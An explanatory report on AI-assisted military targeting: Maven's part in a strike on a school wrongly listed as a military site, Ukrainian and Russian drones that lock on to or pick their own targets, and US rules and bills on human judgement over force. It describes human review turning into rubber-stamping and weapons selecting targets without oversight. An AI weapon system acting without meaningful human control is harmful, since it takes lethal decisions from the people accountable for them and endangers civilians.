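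In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and typed a remark about them into a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

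Targeting staff reportedly used seven-year-old satellite images. The images' age alone doesn't explain the mistake, because images from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, and probably the pitch and the markings. Either the staff didn't look at the images closely, or the information in the database influenced how they interpreted them.

They also had little time. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how each one served the aims of the operation. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry.

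Four people who read Persian could have looked up 1,000 sites on public maps and websites in roughly a week, spending ten minutes on each site (about 167 hours in total). Such a basic search would have missed some civilian sites, but it had a good chance of finding a school with its own website.

US doctrine includes an optional procedure for catching such errors, called target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used this procedure.

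Central Command's civilian-harm team did not review the site either. Cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided not to involve it in planning. Its checks were not mandatory but had become routine in earlier years. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. The team usually mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, so a review would at least have given someone a reason to look for schools.

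### What Maven did and didn't do

The wrong description of the school came from the database, and staff fed it into Maven with the other potential targets. No detector is known to have mislabelled the school, and the label "building" would have been correct. According to The New Indian Express, nothing reported so far shows that an AI system chose the school on its own.

Maven may still have affected how high the school ranked on the target list, because it reportedly helped to prioritise targets in the campaign. Bloomberg reported that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, but it is unclear whether a program or a person recommended it.

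The inquiry's most relevant finding for recognition software is that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Users may have assumed that because Maven combines more than 150 sources, it also compares them. They could then have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, which would be a form of automation bias known as an error of omission.

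Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all examine a target before a strike. But they apparently worked from the same database entry, so their reviews were not independent of one another either. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that confidence in that entry remained high at every stage.

Other intelligence might not have exposed the mistake. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked at the base next door, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officers dropping off their children could have looked like further evidence that the Guard still used the building.

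Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts likewise said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but they added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says. The company's denial is therefore compatible with the officials' account, because a program can work as specified while its users rely on it for a check it was not designed to make.

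Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, held the military responsible, telling Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Such shortages make software attractive but also leave fewer people who know enough to question it.

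A UN fact-finding mission was harsher in September 2026, finding that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, though the mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

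Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Recognition software could protect civilians directly if it were used in these checks. A detector that recognised football pitches and playground markings could have flagged the school at Minab from a recent satellite image.

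One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number and could not have known how many the checks had missed. Staff now have more reason to expect Maven to warn them about bad data, so they may be even less likely to look for it themselves. Maven also can't correct the official database, so if a planner removes a flagged building from one strike list, the old entry will remain for the next planner until someone changes it.

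## Weapons that recognise targets on their own

Engineers were working on automatic target recognition decades before Project Maven, mainly with radar and infrared sensors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the radar work from the statistical methods of the 1970s. In 1978 the satellite Seasat carried the first synthetic aperture radar (SAR) into orbit. This type of radar builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along its path, and works at night and through cloud. In 1993 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed a three-stage system that discarded the parts of a scene that obviously held no target, separated likely targets from natural clutter, and classified each remaining object. Designers chose which features this kind of software compared, such as an object's outline or the pattern of its brightest reflections. Neural networks that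 learn their own features from examples have since taken over most of that work, though they reuse many of the older ideas.

Some weapons have found their own targets for decades. The American anti-ship missile Harpoon, which entered service in 1977, switches on a radar near the end of its flight and homes in on a ship. The crew that fired an early Harpoon could not call it back. The missile needed little recognition because a ship is a large metal object on a fairly plain background. A computer costing a few hundred dollars can now run an object detector on a small drone over land, where targets are smaller, better hidden and mixed with civilian traffic.

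### Who decides what

Recognition software on a weapon can take over a small part of the decision to attack or nearly all of it. The important differences are whether a person or the software picks the target, and how long a person can still stop the attack.

The most limited version is target lock, in which a person finds the target and marks it on the screen, and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it. The Ukrainian drone Bumblebee works this way. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, it comes from a secretive venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the Russian-held village of Borysivka, on a warehouse where a Russian drone crew seemed to be hiding. Two pilots had already lost ordinary drones to jamming. A third, known as Lipa, flew a Bumblebee there while his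 navigator compared the picture with a map. Lipa locked on to the building and handed over control. The drone lost its link as it dived but still hit the outer wall. It is unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

The software only had to find the same patch of the picture in each new frame, without recognising it as a warehouse or identifying who was using it. Even this can fail. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group in Washington.

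Target lock also commits the operator to the attack early. According to Kyiv Post, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones announced on Facebook a module that takes over when the link fails and can follow a stationary target from up to 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly that far. If a child walks up to the target in that time, nobody can call off the attack with the link down. The picture also becomes clearest during those seconds, because at 100 metres each pixel covers a fifth of the width it covers at 500.

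Other software looks for targets itself but leaves a person to choose among them. ZIR, a Ukrainian module for small attack drones, recognises seven types of target and can follow several at once, and the operator picks one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024). Its maker says it recognises targets from 150 to 800 metres away, depending on their type. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 5 to 29 seconds, so unless the operator circles, there is less time to decide than the 45 seconds that Maven's fastest reported user allowed himself. The operator also sees the module's identifications before forming an opinion, which weakens review in the cockpit view as it does at headquarters.

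A person can instead choose only the area and the kind of target, and let the software find individual targets there. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays an account of the Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone, being used this way. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence firm Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them.

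Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the Hornet as a drone with target lock, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He said the systems now at the front largely keep a human in the loop. Both descriptions could be right if crews use the drone in different ways. The operator watches over a Starlink satellite link and could presumably abort an attack the software had begun, but only while the link holds, and steep dives sometimes break it.

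When software picks the individual targets, the choice of area largely determines how often it will be wrong. In the earlier example, 8 percent of the detector's alerts were correct when one vehicle in 500 was a target, compared with 98 percent when half were. Ukraine's recent long-range attacks have hit supply vehicles on the routes between Russia and occupied southern Ukraine, including Crimea. Civilians live there too, so the Hornet's precision depends partly on how many of them are driving when it arrives.

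The best-documented weapons that select targets while a person can intervene are still defensive, such as Patriot batteries with automatic settings. They fire at aircraft and missiles, and their crews sit beside the launcher, so they can intervene even if a radio link fails.

Finally, a weapon may have no link to an operator. Ukrainian investigators say Russia has flown such a weapon against the city of Zaporizhzhia. People chose a petrol station as the destination, software was to choose the exact object to hit there, and nobody could intervene after launch.

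### Drones reported to have selected their own targets

On 6 July 2026 this drone, a small fixed-wing model called a Molniya, killed a 19-year-old student named Tetiana Bubynets and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the investigators' findings in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told him that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting software killing civilians.

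The evidence that nobody was flying the drone is fairly strong. It had a camera but no antenna, and according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), neither it nor the roughly five drones flying with it sent any radio signals. A drone without an antenna could still be flying to programmed coordinates, but the onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, provides evidence that software was choosing the target. Ukrainian officials could open it because its users had not encrypted it. They say they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

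That part of the case therefore depends on how officials of a country at war interpret the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Future cases may be harder to establish because Russian makers could encrypt their software, as Ukrainian makers already do to stop Russia from copying theirs.

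The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The deaths therefore do not show that the software mistook one object for another. If everything had worked, the drone would have hit a fuel tank at a civilian petrol station, because people had sent it there. The city has since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

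Russia's V2U attack drone, which contains the same Nvidia computer, has been in combat since February 2025, and Russia began testing the AI-guided Molniya in May 2026. Ukrainian investigators have linked the computer to four families of Russian weapons, and it may do different jobs in each. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the computer in the V2U compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, probably to reduce the drone's dependence on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams.

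Ukraine may have gone further, and done so earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front two years before with a "Terminator mode" switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Taken literally, this means the software was limited only by area and would attack anyone it found there, including a soldier trying to surrender.

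Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy sells drone technology and was speaking at a press event, where exaggerating would not have hurt him. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews and describes the situation in 2024, found that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield, but it could easily have missed a trial with ten drones.

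Mykhailo Fedorov's statement is easier to believe, because he was Ukraine's defence minister until recently and had little to gain by making it. He told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

### Jamming and hit rates

These cases are exceptions. Most onboard recognition in the war helps a pilot through the last part of a flight, when jamming or the terrain cuts the radio link. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such help (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and attacked several air bases that people had chosen in advance. The attack destroyed or damaged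 as many as 41 aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Ukraine said that when some of the drones lost their signal, software kept them on the planned route, and that the warheads went off automatically when the drones detected their targets.

CSIS reports that onboard guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that an attack now often takes one or two drones, down from eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a hit takes an average of about seven drones at a 15 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

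The improvement may be smaller for experienced pilots. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most units flying first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using the drone's own camera, hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets, according to The Christian Science Monitor. New pilots hit as few as 10 percent. The official expected AI to raise the rate to about 80 percent, which would be eight times the rate of a beginner at 10 percent but 1.6 to 2.7 times the rate of most units. CSIS's lower starting figure looks closer to the rate for beginners. CSIS drew its figures from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and included hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

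These hit rates measure the share of attacks in which the drone reached the object somebody had picked, not how well it recognised targets. If a pilot locks on to a farmer's tractor and the drone hits it, that counts as a success.

Onboard guidance spread quickly from small numbers. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the roughly two million drones it made that year. During 2025, pilots began using drones with automatic features every day. Bumblebee's makers counted more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring, and pilots say the number has since multiplied. But VTC News reports that drones flown entirely by people remain more common and cause most of the casualties.

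### Training on video from the war

Ukraine can train its software on years of footage from the ongoing war. Avengers, a volunteer group that is now part of the defence ministry, began in 2022 by labelling video from fixed roadside cameras to track Russian columns. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, they stopped driving freely along the main roads, and the models trained on this video became much less useful. The team then had to adapt to drone video, in which angles, resolutions and object sizes varied far more.

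According to CSIS, the team wrote common labelling rules and built a large general collection of military images. It keeps a separate collection for testing, which includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of drone or footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. Small models suit attack drones because they run on cheap chips and companies can retrain them quickly.

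Avengers also lets vetted companies train their software on selected footage inside a protected system. A drone maker can request video that matches the altitude, camera and resolution of its product. Labels that people drew to help analysts can therefore also be used to train a weapon to recognise what to attack. The Hornet's developers used thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to Brown. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the Molniya had learned to track objects "in virtual reality", which suggests that its developers used artificial scenes.

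Claims about accuracy conflict most over hidden targets. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys and automatically pick out the launcher or radar at an air-defence site (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). ZIR's maker says the module can find equipment in forests. CSIS also reports that such software counters camouflage that deceives the human eye.

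Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a much less flattering account in March 2026. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more", he said, "because they are all still camouflaged", according to Air Force Times. Makers seldom understate what their own technology can do, so his estimate deserves more weight than the other makers' estimates. It also fits the Institute for the Study of War's finding that combat footage did not show Lancets going after camouflaged targets. His figure probably refers to recall, but he did not explain how he arrived at it.

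Low recall would cancel much of the gain from better guidance. If software recognises 45 of 100 vehicles and the drones hit 75 percent of those, they hit about 34. A pilot who could spot 70 and use target lock would hit about 52 at the same rate. Matviyuk sees automatic targeting as useful mainly in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His company leaves the decision to strike to the operator, partly to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the newspaper also leaves it to the operator.

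Software may replace the pilot sooner in drones that hunt other drones than in those that attack ground targets. The Ukrainian firms The Fourth Law and Odd Systems are developing a camera for interceptors that attack Russia's Shahed drones. In December 2025 they said the camera already detected Shaheds reliably in infrared images, but automatic guidance was unfinished because the targets fly so fast, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian companies unveil camera with auto-targeting module against Shahed attack drones* (2025). A Shahed is easier to recognise than a truck on a road because it stands out against the sky, and the decision to attack it is easier because nobody is on board.

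### American plans

The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $58.5 billion for command and control that uses AI, according to Kraus. The $54 billion includes drones that people fly remotely, so it does not show how much would go to weapons that select their own targets.

Kraus lists several projects from Manson's book, including armed jet skis, more than 30 boats that exchange information without human help, and an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. The drone would qualify as an autonomous weapon. Such weapons would be useful in a war over Taiwan, for which US forces have been collecting images of Chinese ships since 2023. A warship is much easier to recognise than a tank under trees, but a weapon used in the Taiwan Strait would also have to distinguish warships from the many merchant ships and fishing boats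 there.

### Does the analyst's aid lead to the autonomous weapon?

Kraus observes that Maven narrows the gap between assisted and automated targeting. This suggests a path in which armed forces first use recognition software to help analysts, then come to trust it, and eventually let it select targets without them.

The components carry over. Avengers' labelled video serves both analysts and drone makers. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone whose maker insists on keeping people in charge, runs on the same type of Nvidia computer as the Molniya. Shared parts make an autonomous weapon cheaper and quicker to build, but an army still needs a reason to stop requiring human approval.

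A habit of approving proposals could provide one. If reviewers reject only one proposal in 100, a commander may start to regard them as a delay. The commander will notice the 75 minutes that 100 reviews take at 45 seconds each, but will see little evidence of the wrong attack they prevented. The rejection rate may also be low because reviewers have stopped looking closely, in which case they would seem unnecessary even if the software were still making many mistakes.

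Some commanders expect the approval step to be removed. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", according to Kraus. Donahue agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system. He also said, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." His argument is based on competition, so it would apply even to a commander who distrusted the software.

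The war in Ukraine better supports a different explanation, that armies adopt autonomy because they lose contact with their drones. At Borysivka, the pilots turned to software after two radio-controlled drones failed. Experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also name electronic warfare as a main reason for developing autonomous systems. One of them warned that a drone left to fly 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger civilians or friendly troops. People can evidently want autonomy without much trust in recognition, since Matviyuk wants to reduce the human role in flying drones even though he thinks automatic targeting misses most targets.

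A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. CSIS found that Ukraine's military wants to remove its people from direct combat because Russia has many more soldiers. Drone pilots have also become prime targets. For now, Ukraine's plans leave the decision to attack to a person, though CSIS expects that this could give way to looser supervision.

Jamming does not always lead to autonomy, however. When machine vision fell short of expectations in 2024 and early 2025, both sides turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable let a pilot see and steer all the way to the target without leaving any more of the decision to software, though it would be of little use to a Hornet flying 100 miles.

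Decision-support systems have also kept their approval step so far. A person still formally approves each strike, more than eight years after analysts first used Maven's software and with over 100,000 people on the Maven Smart System. This counts against any claim that trust quickly leads to full autonomy. But it does not show how carefully people review strikes, because an officer can keep pressing "accept" long after the review has become a formality.

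The Molniya fits neither explanation neatly. Its designers left out the antenna, giving up remote control from the start rather than losing it to jamming. They may have wanted a drone that needs no pilot and sends no signals for Ukraine to detect. Ukrainian air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. An attacker willing to hit civilian petrol stations does not need very reliable software, so the designers may also have accepted many errors.

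The two main explanations predict different things, as the table shows.

| Where to look | If lost links drive autonomy | If growing trust drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones on fibre-optic cables | Pilots go on choosing targets | Software begins to choose here too |
| Headquarters with secure networks | People go on approving strikes | Approval disappears for some types of target |
| Heavily jammed units new to the software | They let it select targets early | They wait until they have experience with it |
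| Units with long experience and good links | They have little reason to change | They are the first to drop approval |

Testing these predictions would require records from many similar drone units showing how often each unit lost its links, how long it had used recognition software, how many of the software's proposals its operators rejected, and when it first let the software select targets. No such records are public. Purchasing documents would also help. An army worried about jamming would ask for a drone that can finish an attack after the link fails, while one that trusted the software might ask for a drone that attacks without confirmation even when the link is working.

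Both explanations could also be true, one after the other. An army might first let software select targets because of jamming, then cite the results as a reason to do the same where its links are good. Autonomous attacks would then begin in the most heavily jammed sectors and later spread to less jammed ones.

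## The rules on what a human must decide

No published American law or policy appears to specify how long a reviewer must look at a proposed target or what evidence to consult before approving it. The closest is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon weapons policy that dates from 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

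The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A crew that sent a drone to attack any T-72 it found in a valley would be using an autonomous weapon, because a model of tank is not a specific group. If the crew had picked out a particular column of T-72s, the weapon would be semi-autonomous.

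Autonomous weapons normally go through senior review twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before it enters use. Many systems do not go through this review, as the table shows.

| System | Treatment under the directive | Senior review |
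|---|---|---|
| Software that proposes targets and is not part of a weapon | Not covered | No |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised battery that defends a crewed base against incoming missiles | Autonomous weapon, exempt from review | No |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of tank | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

At the second review, the officials check that tests were realistic, that operators' training covers the weapon's limits, and that lawyers have examined it. They also check that someone will watch for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process for "urgent military need".

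The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. Testers must use realistic conditions and assume an enemy who takes countermeasures, which should expose a detector that fails in snow or mistakes decoys for targets. The directive sets no minimum precision or recall. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some flexibility makes sense, because a missile interceptor and an anti-tank drone need different standards. But outsiders can't tell what standard the officials applied. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

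In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so the phrase could mean approving each target, or only choosing an area and a type of target before launch. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving such ambiguities in place when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated copy that the phrase did not change and has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

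The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor guarantees that a human will approve every strike, though people sometimes describe it in those ways. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

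### Where software that recommends targets falls

The Maven Smart System can avoid senior review in two ways. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so none of its rules apply if the Pentagon treats Maven as information software. If Maven is a weapons system, as General Donahue agreed it was, it could still avoid review as a semi-autonomous one. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select.

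The directive's effect then depends on what counts as control. Under the directive, an officer who accepts 80 proposed targets in an hour has selected them, just as an officer who studies a village for an hour and picks one house has selected that house. If the first officer had stopped looking at the pictures, he would arguably no longer control the decision. But the directive has no test for this, such as measuring how many known errors he rejects.

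Treating Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would still bring some benefits. Its developers would have to test it realistically, make its data sources auditable, and give operators an interface they can easily understand. Commands would have to train users on its limitations, which might have corrected the belief at Central Command that Maven would flag old intelligence. Reviewers would be better informed, but they would not have to work more slowly or more independently.

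The directive is also poorly suited to errors in which a person approves the wrong target. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. If a database describes a school as part of a military base and a commander approves an attack on it, the missile hits the building he chose, so the weapon has performed as intended even though nobody meant to attack a school.

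CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would reflect how much such software now shapes the decision. The difficulty is deciding which weapon rules should then apply to it. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or the surroundings it is meant for change substantially. If that rule had applied to Maven in 2022, the contractors who retrained its models overnight for Ukraine might have waited months for approval, while analysts kept using models that could hardly recognise a tank in snow. A quick test of each new model on local images would catch many of the same problems with much less delay.

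### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how the order had made the fairly obscure directive central to an argument about AI in war. No revised text seems to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy, although the Pentagon could have made unpublished changes.

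The memorandum suggests what a new version might contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it could meet that standard. The memorandum also keeps commanders at every level accountable, but accountability after a strike does not oblige anyone to review the target more carefully beforehand.

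In April, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official account of how US forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change, and the document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

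A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That could be true of current practice, since the new chapter is about the future. The doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. The version approved in April suggests a future with less human involvement, but does not specify what humans would still have to do.

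### What Congress has proposed

A provision of Congress's annual defence authorisation act, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice would have to explain the reason for the waiver, the weapon involved and how long the waiver would last. It could come after the weapon was already in use. Maven needs no waiver, because the senior review does not apply to it.

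The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

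The records could be most useful for checking human review. If they included each proposal, the time the reviewer spent on it and the outcome, an inspector could find units where reviewers never rejected a proposal. An investigator could also trace a wrong strike back to the label that started it. Both uses would depend on whether the final law covered Maven and whether anyone read the records. As Liang describes it, the draft sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a second opinion.

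The same draft would forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed also banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out, so the draft would not restrict AI recommendations even for nuclear weapons.

Several Democrats, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, the sponsor of the AI Guardrails Act, had offered rival bills. The committee mostly adopted a text by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It also accepted a proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton to study whether AI erodes essential military skills. The study might be useful because poor recognition skills probably cause many wrong approvals.

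The House committee's version is weaker. It requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the detail to the department. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain in mid-November, and a few days later Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that the two chambers were still negotiating. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over the committees in January. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Reed as the likely chair of the Senate committee, so his framework could return even if the final act omits it.

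### Who would do the checking

The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that AI weapons work in realistic conditions. The office could have to do this extra work with fewer people and less money. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

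The draft might also move some testing closer to the people who want the weapons. One section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth ordered planning for a similar command on 30 September. Testers who work alongside users can find faults quickly, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven, but a commander whose job is to field autonomous weapons has a reason to pass them in testing.

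KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps towards following the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. But four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with those guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

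Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing shortage is better established, because the division that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Without monitoring, a command might not notice that a detector had become less accurate in new terrain.

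The Pentagon has also cut staff who work on civilian harm. In 2025 it moved to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helped commands plan operations and learn from past mistakes. Central Command's team was down to one person before the war with Iran. These staff are the most likely to question a target for reasons other than how it looks from above, so losing them makes review less independent, whatever the directive requires.

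### Limits set by companies

Companies that supply the software have sometimes set their own limits. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees objected to the work. It then pledged not to design AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

Maven continued after Google withdrew. Google's pledge might not have ruled out its original work on the project, because software that counts cars for an analyst isn't mainly meant to cause injury, even if the count later informs a strike. A supplier often can't know which labels will lead to an attack.

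Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was about a narrower limit. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including the supply-chain designation that Anthropic challenged in court. By October Maven was running on other companies' models.

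Anthropic's limit applied only where no person decides, so it would not have slowed the review of Maven's proposals. Its model Claude reportedly suggested and ranked targets in Iran during the dispute. The company had accepted the directive's distinction between recommending and deciding. It may have had good reasons, since a supplier cannot easily judge how carefully officers review targets on a classified network.

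The June memorandum makes such limits harder to maintain. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads these requirements as aimed at companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. A company could argue that agreeing on a restriction at the start is different from switching off a system later, but few would want to risk their contracts by testing that argument.

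### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The talks require consensus, so one government can block an outcome that nearly all the others want.

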